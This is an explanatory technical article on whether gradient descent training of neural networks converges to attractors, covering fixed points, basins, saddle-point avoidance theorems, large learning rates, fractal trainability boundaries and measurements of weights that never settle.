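# Does Gradient Descent Converge to Attractors? What Dynamical-Systems Accounts of Neural Network Training Can and Cannot Explain

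## What it would mean for training to reach an attractor

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A toy classifier may have fewer than a hundred, while large language models have many billions. Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's outputs on the training examples and the correct outputs. Because the loss depends on the weights, we can picture it as a height above the space of all weight settings, forming a loss landscape with hills, valleys and passes. With two weights, this landscape is an ordinary surface, but a billion weights give it a billion horizontal directions, so intuitions about physical terrain will sometimes mislead.

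At any weight setting the gradient ∇L collects the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights the other way:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights at once, and the learning rate η scales the step. The computer puts the new weights back into the same formula and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Mathematicians call a rule that repeatedly turns the present state into the next one an iterated map or discrete dynamical system. They have studied such systems for more than a century, and writing about neural networks has borrowed much of their vocabulary. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) makes a common version of the claim, that the minima or flat valleys of the loss are the attractors of training and that their basins divide the space of weights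 among them. That is a fair description of a marble in syrup, which moves continuously, but gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and this alone is enough to make the description fail.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A stationary point is a weight setting where the gradient of the full training loss is zero. Gradient descent started exactly there stays there, so the stationary points of the loss are the fixed points of the map. Some are minima, where no nearby point has lower loss, and some are maxima. The rest are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the top of a mountain pass.

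An attractor is a set of states that the dynamics approach from all nearby starts and then do not leave. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, distinguish two properties that a fixed point can have. It is Lyapunov stable if everything that starts close enough stays close, and asymptotically stable if the distance also shrinks to zero. A single point is an attractor if it is asymptotically stable, but Lyapunov stability alone is not enough. A coin on a level table is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because a coin pushed a centimetre stays a centimetre from where it started.

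The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the dynamics end in a given attractor. Many machine-learning papers also use "basin" for a set of solutions connected by straight lines along which the loss stays low. That usage describes only the loss landscape, so "linearly connected region" is a safer name. For networks that start from random weights, a weaker requirement for an attractor is often enough. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematician John Milnor's definition, which counts a fixed point as an attractor if the starting points that lead to it fill a positive volume, so that a random start has some chance, however small, of ending there.

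### One weight and five learning rates

Take a network with a single weight x and the loss L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature of the parabola. The slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent replaces x by x − ηSx, which is (1 − ηS)x. Every step multiplies x by the same number. With S = 10 and a start at x = 1:

| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − 10η | First values of x | Long-run behaviour |
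|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | converges from one side |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | converges while alternating in sign |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | cycles for ever |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | diverges |

The landscape is the same in every row. At a learning rate of 0.15 the minimum attracts every start on the line, at 0.2 it attracts nothing, and at 0.25 it repels. For the minimum to attract, the multiplier must lie strictly between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/S, or equivalently S < 2/η. Whether a minimum is an attractor therefore depends on the learning rate. In gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows in the limit of vanishing learning rate, the threshold disappears and every strict minimum attracts.

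With many weights, the Hessian replaces S. This matrix of second derivatives of the loss gives the curvature in every direction. Close to a minimum, the problem splits along the Hessian's eigenvectors into independent one-weight problems, each with its own eigenvalue λ and multiplier 1 − ηλ. An isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction attracts if the largest eigenvalue, which *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) calls the sharpness, is below 2/η, because all the other eigenvalues are then below that limit too. Small eigenvalues slow convergence. At η = 0.15, a direction with λ = 10 halves its error at every step, while a direction with λ = 0.1 needs about 46 steps to do the same, so a network can look fully trained long before it reaches the minimum.

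Real losses are not parabolas, and beyond the threshold the oscillation need not grow without limit. The learning rate also changes the basins, so the loss alone does not determine them. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) works this out exactly for the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a hilltop at 0. Under gradient flow, a weight that starts to the right of the hilltop ends at 1. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 does the same from x = 1.5, but from x = 1.9 the first step overshoots the hilltop and lands near −0.58, and the weight settles at −1. At this learning rate, starts beyond about 2.24 in either direction diverge and belong to no basin.

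### A curve of minima

So far each minimum has been an isolated point, but in large networks minima are usually not isolated. An example with two weights is enough to see why. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall factor is 1. The loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at a = b = 1 and at a = 2, b = ½.

If weights at (1, 1) are moved along the curve to (2, ½), they stay there, because the gradient is zero. If they are moved off the curve to (1.3, 0.8), gradient descent with η = 0.1 returns them to the curve, but at about (1.29, 0.78). The Hessian explains both results. At every point on the curve, it has a zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve, where the multiplier is exactly 1, and a positive eigenvalue across it. No single point on the curve is an attractor, because weights that start at a neighbouring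 point on the curve stay there. A stretch of the curve can still attract all nearby weights, but the curve as a whole does not, because the curvature across it rises towards its ends and exceeds 2/η, which makes those parts unstable. Chemnitz and colleagues plot a run for a loss of this shape that starts at (2.5, 0.41), beside an unstable part of the curve. The weights move away and settle on a stable part elsewhere.

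Chemnitz and colleagues quote a more general theorem for networks with more weights than constraints, where each output on each training example counts as one constraint. For almost every training set, the weights that fit it exactly, if there are any, form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of constraints. A network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 images with ten outputs each, would have a 500,000-dimensional surface of perfect solutions. Language models trained on trillions of words mostly fall outside the theorem, because their constraints outnumber their weights. They can still have level directions, because in many architectures doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those going out leaves every output unchanged, as in the trade between a and b.

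Danovski and colleagues tested the definition of an attracting point on a very small network, with 83 weights, trained to classify irises into three species using four measurements of each flower. They trained it for 4,000 passes over the data at η = 0.01, displaced each weight by at most a hundred-millionth, and continued training the original and the displaced copies. Near an attracting point with positive curvature in all directions, the copies should approach the original exponentially fast. Instead, the distance mostly stayed level or shrank slowly, and it occasionally grew. They concluded that such solutions are "not strictly attractive fixed points". They favour the explanation that the minima form a surface, which would produce this pattern, but they also allow for nearby saddles. Training may also have been unfinished, since the loss they used can keep falling as the weights grow.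 The experiment provides stronger evidence against a simple attracting point than for any one of these alternatives.

The weights may keep changing even after training reaches an attracting set. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) considers as candidates the regions of weight space determined by a network's symmetries. Training can become confined to one of these regions, and the paper cites numerical evidence that the motion inside is chaotic, so the weights keep moving within bounds.

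### Random batches and other changes to the rule

Almost nobody trains a large network with the exact gradient, because each step would require a pass through all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Each batch defines its own map, and SGD applies a randomly chosen one at each step.

Suppose the training set has two examples, with losses 5(x − 1)² and 5(x + 1)². Their average is 5x² + 5, which has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 10, as before. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches 0 in one step. SGD that draws one example at a time, with the same η, jumps to the minimum of whichever example it draws, so x moves randomly between 1 and −1 and never settles at 0. With η = 0.05, x moves half the distance to that minimum at each step, and over a long run its values spread evenly between −1 and 1. This even spread is an invariant measure,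 which is a probability distribution over weights that another training step leaves unchanged. The distribution of x converges to it even though x itself keeps moving. Hofmann similarly describes persistent noise in general as blurring attracting points and cycles into clouds and allowing the weights to move from one basin into another, though very rarely while the noise is small.

The exception is a weight setting that fits every example perfectly. The gradient there is zero on every batch, so SGD stops too, but the 2/η rule no longer determines whether the minimum attracts. Suppose two examples have losses that share a minimum at 0 but have curvatures 1 and 19. The average curvature is 10, and at η = 0.15 gradient descent halves the error at every step. SGD multiplies the error by 0.85 or −1.85 with equal chance, so one step of each kind enlarges it by a factor of about 1.57, and the minimum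 that attracts gradient descent repels SGD. Chemnitz and colleagues give a general criterion based on the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which each step changes the error's size. When the exponent is negative, the minimum attracts (in their sense, and leaving aside some exceptional minima), and when it is positive, the minimum does not.

Practical training changes the rule further, and each change makes a different dynamical system:

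- Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero at every step. Adding the penalty 0.05(a² + b²) to the loss ½(ab − 1)² destroys the curve of minima and leaves two isolated ones, at a = b ≈ 0.95 and its mirror image. At a small enough learning rate these really are attracting points, although the training loss itself is not stationary at either of them.
- Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the present one, so the state now includes a velocity as well as the weights. With the fraction at 0.9, the stability limit for S = 10 rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and the learning rate of 0.25 that diverged above converges.
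- A learning-rate schedule changes the map from one step to the next. The standard theorems about attractors assume one unchanging map. Worse, if the schedule takes η down to zero, the weights can come to a halt wherever they happen to be, attractor or no attractor.

Practitioners commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and this alone can make the weights stop moving. Weights that stop under such a schedule are therefore weak evidence that training has reached an attractor.

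### Attractors in activations and in conversations

Researchers also use the word "attractor" to describe networks that have already been trained. Chemnitz and colleagues distinguish the dynamics *of* a network, in which the weights change over training steps, from the dynamics *on* a network, in which signals move through it while the weights stay fixed. The Hopfield network is the classic example of dynamics on a network. Its units update one another until their activity reaches a fixed pattern, which serves as a stored memory.

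*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure time in a language model: by the layers a signal passes through, by training steps, and by the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generates. When time is measured in tokens, a chatbot stuck repeating a phrase is in something like an attractor, and so is a model that keeps rewording a sentence and ends up alternating between two versions. Farid cautions that a forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, too few to show long-run behavior, and that a growing text never returns to an earlier state, so a loop exists only in its most recent tokens.

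An attractor in the training sense is a set of weight settings. Training produces the weights that make loops in a conversation possible, but those weights do not change while the model generates text, and such a loop is not evidence that they had settled when training ended.

### Three questions

The weights can keep moving after the loss curve flattens. They can drift along a curve of minima at constant loss, or fluctuate within a region where the average loss is steady. Checking whether they have settled therefore requires tracking the weights or the full gradient, preferably while the learning rate is still well above zero.

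The place that training reaches could be an isolated minimum, a stretch of a curve, the neighbourhood of a saddle that the weights have not yet left, a cycle, or a cloud of points. These differ in sharpness and in how the weights would respond to a small push, and only some of them are attractors.

One test of an attractor account is whether it predicted new behaviour in advance. The prediction could rest on a precursor, a quantity that changes before the behaviour appears and that someone could have measured at the time. It could also rest on a calculation like the one for the parabola, where knowing that S = 10 is enough to tell, before taking a single step, that a learning rate of 0.15 will converge and 0.25 will not. Looking at a finished training run with a plateau and a sudden drop and saying that the network left one basin for another does not pass this test, because that description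 fits almost any such curve and predicts nothing.

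## The theorem that gradient descent avoids saddle points

Weights that land exactly on a saddle stay there, even if the loss is lower nearby. Optimisation researchers long treated this as a serious obstacle because saddles far outnumber minima in many problems. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start converges to a strict saddle with probability zero if the learning rate is small enough. Their title is stronger than this theorem, because weights that don't converge to a saddle may not converge at all, and may still spend a long time near saddles.

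### The assumptions

A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- The loss has continuous second derivatives.
- Its curvature has a ceiling K. No eigenvalue of the Hessian, at any weight setting, is larger than K in absolute value.
- The learning rate is constant and lies below 1/K.
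- The start comes from a distribution that gives zero probability to every set of zero volume. Gaussian and uniform distributions qualify, but a rule that always sets b = −a does not. On the loss ½(ab − 1)² such starts can lead straight to the saddle at the origin.

Lee and colleagues also had to assume that there are at most countably many saddles, as when each one is isolated, to rule them all out at once. Symmetries in a network often produce continuous families of saddles instead. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed the countability assumption. They also relaxed the requirement that curvature have a ceiling everywhere, which even a cubic polynomial violates. Curvature needs a ceiling only on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves if it starts there.

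The strictness assumption is harder to drop. With a single weight y, the loss y³ is level at 0 and falls away to the left. Its curvature at 0 is zero, so 0 is not a strict saddle. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves from 0.5 to 0.425, then to 0.371, and keeps approaching 0 in ever smaller steps, as it does from every nearby positive start. Networks can have degenerate points too. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has a strict saddle at the origin, but adding a third weight to the chain gives ½(abc − 1)², whose Hessian at the origin is entirely zero, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so puts kinks in the loss.

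### Why almost every start misses the saddle

Near a saddle, gradient descent again multiplies the displacement along each Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, which is greater than 1 when λ is negative. Even a tiny displacement in such a direction grows, so the saddle is an unstable fixed point of the map.

Some starts still reach the saddle. For a purely quadratic loss, they are the starts with no component in the growing directions, and they form a flat subspace. For other losses the subspace bends. By the stable manifold theorem, if gradient descent stays inside a small ball around the saddle forever, its starting point lies on a single smooth surface. (The full version of the theorem also allows for directions with a multiplier of exactly 1.) The surface has at least one dimension fewer than the space of weights, so it has zero volume, like a sheet of paper with no thickness.

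That argument applies only inside the ball, but the random start could be anywhere. A run that converges to the saddle must enter the ball after some finite number of steps T and stay there, so T steps must carry its starting point onto the surface. The gradients at two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points. Because the learning rate η is below 1/K, one step cannot move two different points to the same place, and the map has a smooth inverse. Applying the inverse T times to the surface, which has zero volume, gives another set of zero volume. There is one such set for each value of T, so there are countably many, and their union also has zero volume. For continuous families of saddles, Panageas and Piliouras cover the family with balls and use a standard lemma to keep only countably many of them.

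Without the limit, a positive volume of starts could reach a saddle. On the parabola with curvature 10, one step at η = 0.1 took every start to 0. If a loss had this shape along a saddle's growing direction, over some stretch away from the saddle, one step could move every point in that stretch onto the thin surface, and those starts would then reach the saddle.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended the argument to several other training rules, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, extended it to a method that searches for a suitable learning rate at every step. They replace the limit on curvature with the property the proof needs, that the set of points a step carries into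 a set of zero volume also has zero volume. These extensions matter because networks often train with sharpness near 2/η, twice what the original theorem permits.

### A saddle between two minima

Both Lee and colleagues and Panageas and Piliouras illustrate the theorem with the loss

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

which has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Up to a constant, the part in y is the loss with two minima that Hofmann analysed. With η = 0.1 the update is:

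new x = 0.9x

new y = 1.1y − 0.1y³

If y starts at 0, it stays there while x shrinks, and the run converges to the saddle. Every other start with y between −1.9 and 1.9 converges to a minimum, (0, 1) if y starts positive and (0, −1) if it starts negative. The theorem applies in this strip because no step leaves it and the curvature inside stays below 10. Panageas and Piliouras make the same check for y between −2 and 2 with a learning rate of 1/12. Farther out, the curvature exceeds 10, and other lines also lead to the saddle. For example, a run that starts at y = √11, about 3.32, lands exactly on y = 0 after one step. These lines have zero area too, so a random start has zero probability of being on one.

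Gradient descent that starts slightly off the line escapes the saddle, but it can take many steps. While y is small, each step multiplies it by about 1.1, so a start at y = 0.000001 needs about 120 steps to reach 0.1, and a start at 10⁻¹² needs about 265. During those 120 steps, the part of the loss that depends on y falls by only 0.005, out of an eventual fall of 0.25. This stretch looks like a plateau on a loss curve. Such plateaus appear in real training runs, and deep linear networks have a particularly clear sequence of them.

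### Escape can take exponentially long

The number of steps needed to escape a single saddle grows only logarithmically as the initial displacement shrinks, so the delay is rarely serious. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth loss on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn, where d is the number of weights. While the weights escape the first saddle along one direction, gradient descent shrinks their displacement along the direction that leads away from the second. They therefore arrive at the second saddle much closer to its thin surface, and the delay grows from one saddle to the next.

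In the construction, the total number of steps needed to get past each saddle is at least e + 1 (about 3.7) times the total for the previous one, so getting past ten saddles takes at least 130,000 times as long as getting past one. The starting points are ordinary, drawn uniformly from a cube, and the curvature grows no faster than a polynomial in d. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows exponential delays with only two weights.

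Adding noise can remove the difficulty. Du and colleagues compare gradient descent with a version that adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small. On their loss, the perturbed version spends about the same number of steps at every saddle and, with high probability, reaches a minimum in polynomial time. In the example above, a push that put y at 0.01 would cut the 120 steps to about 24. The random batches of SGD have this effect only if their noise acts in the direction of escape. Du and colleagues expect general SGD to be exponentially slow in the worst case too, unless its noise has some minimum strength in every direction.

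These examples show that "probability zero" describes what happens over infinite time, so it does not guarantee that a finite training run will escape the saddles. The examples are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they do not show that ordinary networks meet long chains of saddles that each take longer to escape than the last.

### What it takes to prove convergence

Weights that never settle trivially avoid converging to a saddle, so a separate argument has to show that they settle. For gradient flow, Ahmadova (2023), in *Convergence results for gradient flow and gradient descent systems*, proves that if the path stays bounded, the loss approaches a limit and the gradient shrinks to zero. The weights may still not converge, even on a smooth loss with only two weights. In a standard construction, a groove spirals in towards a ring of stationary points, and the path follows it round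 forever, ever more slowly.

The mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved an inequality that excludes such grooves for analytic losses, those that equal a convergent power series around every point. Near a stationary point with loss f*, an analytic loss f satisfies

|∇f| ≥ m (f − f*)ᵃ

for some m > 0 and some exponent a below 1, wherever f is slightly above f*. The slope cannot be tiny while the loss still has far to fall. Under gradient flow, the distance travelled for each unit of loss is 1/|∇f|, so the inequality puts a limit on it. Adding up these distances from the present loss down to f* gives a total of at most

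(f − f*)¹⁻ᵃ / (m(1 − a))

which is finite because a is below 1. A path of finite length has to end somewhere. For the parabola ½Sx², the exponent is ½ and the formula gives exactly |x|, the distance to the minimum.

Lee and colleagues use a version of this argument for finite steps. If the weights stay bounded, the loss satisfies the inequality, all the saddles are strict and the learning rate is below 1/K, then gradient descent from a random start converges to a local minimum with probability one. This combined result justifies the title of their paper. The exponent also determines the speed of convergence. Up to a = ½, the distance shrinks at least geometrically, but for a loss like y⁴, where a = ¾, it is only guaranteed to shrink like one over the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps.

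The loss is analytic for networks with tanh activations and squared error, but not for ReLU networks. Ahmadova cites a proof that the losses of ReLU networks still satisfy a suitable inequality when the target function and the input distribution are both piecewise polynomial.

Even this stronger result does not identify which minimum gradient descent reaches or guarantee that it is a good one. In some problems, such as matrix completion, every local minimum is also a global one, so they are all equally good. This is not true of neural networks in general. Panageas and Piliouras hypothesize that better minima have proportionately larger basins, but their theorem neither supports nor contradicts this. Simulations of shallow and deep networks suggest that training usually ends near a stationary point that is not a global minimum but has a loss close to the lowest possible.

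### Classifiers with no finite minimum

The assumption that the weights stay bounded fails in one of the most common settings, training a classifier with cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs raises these probabilities and lowers the loss further. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite weight setting is a global minimum.

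With one weight w and one training example, the loss can be log(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its slope is negative everywhere, so gradient descent has no fixed point and therefore no attracting fixed point. Instead, w increases forever, though more and more slowly. At η = 1, it is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

Even when the weights grow without bound, their direction may converge. With two weights and the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + log(1 + e⁻ᵇ), a start at (3, 0) leads to about (6.9, 6.9) after a thousand steps. Both weights keep growing, but their ratio approaches 1. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry and colleagues, 2018) proved the general result for linear classifiers whose training examples can be separated perfectly. The length of the weight vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction converges to the one with the widest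 margin between the classes. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to networks in which scaling all the weights by some factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. Once the loss is low enough, any direction that the weights keep returning to satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin, though it may not have the widest margin. Without weight decay, which restores a finite minimum, an attractor account of such a classifier has to be about directions.

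### Large learning rates and fractal boundaries

Above the limit of 1/K, the theory is much less complete, but there are exact results for simple losses. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study a family that includes ½(ab − 1)². For almost every start (a, b), they give the largest learning rate at which gradient descent converges to a minimum. With s = a² + b², it is the smaller of 1 and

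8 / (s + √(s² − 16(ab − 1)))

On the curve of minima the sharpness is s, so a minimum there stops attracting at a learning rate of 2/s. For starts close to a minimum with s above 4, however, the formula gives a limit of about 4/s, which is twice as large. Near (2.5, 0.41), the minima lose their stability at about 0.31, yet gradient descent from that point converges for rates up to about 0.62. At η = 0.5, the weights swing across the curve with growing amplitude, pass close to the saddle at the origin after eight steps, and settle near (−1, −1), on the other branch of the curve. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves for more general losses that, under certain conditions, runs that start near a minimum converge to the surface of minima even when η equals 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum.

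In Liang and Montúfar's problem, a short calculation predicts whether a run will converge. Predicting where it will end is much harder near the boundary between the starts that converge and those that do not. Every neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains some starts that lead to minima with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle. The starts that lead to the saddle still have zero volume, but random starts from the same neighbourhood reach minima with sharpness anywhere in the possible range below 2/η, so measuring the start more precisely does not make the end predictable.

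The loss with two minima shows how such sensitivity arises. At η = 0.1, runs that start with y between 0 and 3.32 end at (0, 1). If y starts between 3.32 and 4.32, the first step overshoots the saddle and the run ends at (0, −1). If y starts between 4.32 and 4.53, the run ends at (0, 1) again. The strips of starting points keep alternating between the two minima as y approaches 4.58, and each is about one-fifth as wide as the one before. Runs that start beyond 4.58 diverge.

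Without regularisation, the boundary in Liang and Montúfar's problem is smooth, apart from sets of zero volume. Adding weight decay makes it fractal, with fine structure at every scale, and Liang and Montúfar estimate a dimension of 1.249 for the curve that describes its shape. So although weight decay turned a curve of minima into isolated attracting points, it also makes it harder to tell which starting points will reach them.

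Fractals also appear in experiments with small networks, mostly when the learning rates are varied rather than the starting weights. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) fixed the starting weights of a network with 16 hidden units and varied the learning rates of its two layers. Most runs lasted 500 steps. The boundary between successful and divergent runs remained intricate under magnification by more than ten orders of magnitude. This was true in all six set-ups he tried, including one with random batches and one that varied the mean of the initial weights along with the learning rate. He chose the regions to magnify by hand, and he notes that some parts of the boundary are not fractal, such as where the first layer barely learns and training reduces to linear regression.

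*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) also reports fractal-like boundaries for small language-model architectures. It says that Sohl-Dickstein counted a run as successful if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its initial loss. A run can pass that test while its weights are still moving, so his pictures show where training avoids diverging, but not where it reaches an attractor. The effect doesn't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to a simple loss and finds a fractal boundary once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

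## Two large networks whose weights never settled

The proofs of convergence assume an exact gradient, a small learning rate and weights that stay bounded. People who train large networks use random batches and much larger learning rates, so only measurement can show whether the weights settle. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this in an image classifier and a language model in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021). In both, the training loss levelled off while the gradient of the full loss stayed well above zero.

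### Measuring the full gradient

The image classifier was ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual procedure, training for 90 epochs (passes over the data) with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was cut tenfold every 30 epochs. They tracked the loss, the norm (length) of the full gradient, and the noise, which is how widely the gradients of single examples scatter around the full gradient. The loss flattened out within each 30-epoch stage. The gradient norm hardly changed and stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 over the whole run, while the noise grew.

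A gradient norm of 0.5 is large for a network whose loss is level. A small step against a gradient of norm g, with learning rate η, lowers the loss by about ηg², which is 0.025 for g = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Two hundred such steps would lower the loss by 5, about its level early in training, and one epoch contains thousands of steps. If the loss still stays level, something must be cancelling the decrease at nearly every step.

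Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the result away. The obvious suspect was the learning rate, so they trained the network again at three constant rates, for 90 epochs each:

| Learning rate | Gradient norm over the run | Noise over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.4 to 0.5 | about 3.2 to 4 |
| 0.01 | about 0.6 to 1.2 | about 8 to 10 |
| 0.001 | about 0.5 to 2 | about 12 to 16 |

If the curvature had a fixed upper bound, a smaller learning rate should have brought the weights closer to a stationary point. Instead, the gradient, the noise and the sharpness all grew.

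At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the loss was still falling after 90 epochs, so the runs may have been too short. Zhang and colleagues extended the 0.01 run to 300 epochs. They saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm stayed between about 0.6 and 1. They did not extend the 0.001 run, so the effect of training long enough at a very small rate remains unknown.

To test whether the effect was peculiar to one architecture, they trained Transformer-XL, a language model that carries information from one stretch of text to the next, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used three constant learning rates and one gradually decreasing schedule, for 200,000 steps each. The gradient norm never fell far below 0.2 in any run. They describe Transformer-XL as differentiable and conclude that the kinks of ReLU do not cause the effect. That argument is doubtful,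 because the standard Transformer-XL has ReLU units in its feed-forward layers.

The last possible explanation for the nonzero gradient norm was measurement error. Computing the exact gradient over all of ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from a large random sample. This biases the norm upwards, because sampling noise makes the estimate nonzero even where the true gradient is zero. The noise adds an amount to the squared norm that halves whenever the sample size doubles. When they tested ten sample sizes, the estimated norm fell from 2.68 with the smallest to 0.76, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 with the four largest, the last of which held about 160,000 images. All ten values fit the halving pattern closely, and extrapolating it gives a true norm of about 0.69, so sampling error explains very little of the norm measured with a large sample.

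The result is limited, though, to networks that do not fit their training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that the network could fit almost perfectly, the gradient norm did go to zero. They expected this, because with bounded weights the gradient of the cross-entropy loss must shrink as the loss does.

### A level loss from jumping weights

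Zhang and colleagues reproduce the effect with two weights and the loss

f = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂

The loss's curvature never exceeds 100, so the threshold for the learning rate is 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.01 the weights converge to a minimum at (−π/2, π/2), where the loss is −100. At η = 0.04 the weights never settle. They keep jumping among a few points in the last 500 of 2,000 steps, and the loss and gradient norm jump with them.

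A change of coordinates makes this easy to follow by hand. Let s be how far the sum θ₁ + θ₂ is from its value at the minimum. Gradient descent then gives

new s = s − 100η sin s

and the displacement of the difference θ₁ − θ₂ obeys the same rule. At η = 0.01 a start at s = 1 goes to 0.16, then 0.0007, then practically 0. At η = 0.03 it goes to −1.52, 1.47, −1.51, 1.48 and closes in on an alternation between 1.496 and −1.496. Farid gives the general name for this, a period-doubling bifurcation. As η passes 0.02, the minimum stops attracting and a two-step cycle appears around it. At 0.04 the two-step cycle is itself unstable, so the motion is more complicated. At larger learning rates, such maps can become chaotic.

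When the sum and the difference both alternate at η = 0.03, the loss stays constant at about −7.5, while the gradient norm is about 99.7. Anyone who watched only the loss would see a flat line and might think training had finished, although the lowest possible loss is −100.

The weights have no limit here, but the share of time they spend at each of the two points converges to one half. These shares form an invariant measure because another step swaps the two points without changing the shares. The average of any continuous function of the weights over the run also converges, which is called convergence in time average. Zhang and colleagues saw a hint of this in ResNet-101, where the loss averaged over all the batches of an epoch gave a much smoother curve than the loss on all the data at the epoch's final weights.

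### What the theorems prove

The main theorem depends on the fact that when we add up the changes in loss from one step to the next, everything cancels except the first loss and the last. If the loss always lies between 0 and 10, the average change over n steps is at most 10/n.

Zhang and colleagues devote most of their work to proving, without assuming a limit on curvature, that the loss stays bounded. Their proof covers fully connected networks with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, provided that the initial weights and the learning rate are small enough. Under these conditions, weight decay pulls the weights inwards at least as strongly as any batch can push them outwards. Because the batches are random, the average expected change shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. The condition on the initial weights often fails in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside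 a layer, so they prove a separate version for those networks.

This result is modest because any process with a bounded loss satisfies it, even one that moves the weights at random within limits. Only the proof of boundedness is specific to gradient descent. The average change can also vanish while the loss keeps oscillating over longer and longer periods. Zhang and colleagues cite a construction by the mathematician Jean-Christophe Yoccoz in which a time average never converges, although the map is continuous and the states stay bounded. They prove only that the distributions repeatedly come close to an invariant measure, at ever later times. The theorem does not show how low the loss ends up or how well the network generalises.

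The invariant measure also doesn't have to be unique. In the sine example, weights that start exactly at the minimum stay there even at η = 0.03, so a distribution concentrated on that point is invariant too. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that there are generally infinitely many invariant measures, and that runs from different starts can have different time averages. It therefore tracks the function the network computes instead of the weights, because some statistics of that function can converge to the same distribution regardless of the start.

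Invariant measures help explain why the loss drops again after a cut in the learning rate η. On average, following the gradient lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η, and overshooting in curved directions raises it by an amount proportional to η². Under an invariant measure these two effects cancel. Cutting η tenfold makes the decrease ten times smaller but the increase roughly a hundred times smaller, so the next step lowers the loss on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough cut always has this effect, but their proof covers only a single step. From the same balance, they give what they call a heuristic argument that the squared gradient norm should be roughly proportional to the product of the learning rate, the sharpness along the step and the mean squared batch gradient. If this is roughly right, the larger gradients at smaller rates mean that the product of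 the sharpness and the mean squared batch gradient grew by a larger factor than the rate fell.

### Cycles and chaos in small networks

Random batches make it hard to tell a cycle from noise, so the clearest examples of cycles come from small networks trained with the exact gradient. In *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*, Nar and Sastry (2018) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 20 hidden units to fit a function at 1,000 points. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the network settled on a good fit. At 0.0003, it eventually alternated between two functions, one on odd steps and the other on even steps.

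A smaller learning rate doesn't always prevent this. Nar and Sastry give the example of the loss ⅔|x|^(3/2), which has a single minimum at 0 but infinite curvature there. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with learning rate η ends up alternating between η²/4 and −η²/4, so lowering η shrinks the oscillation but never removes it.

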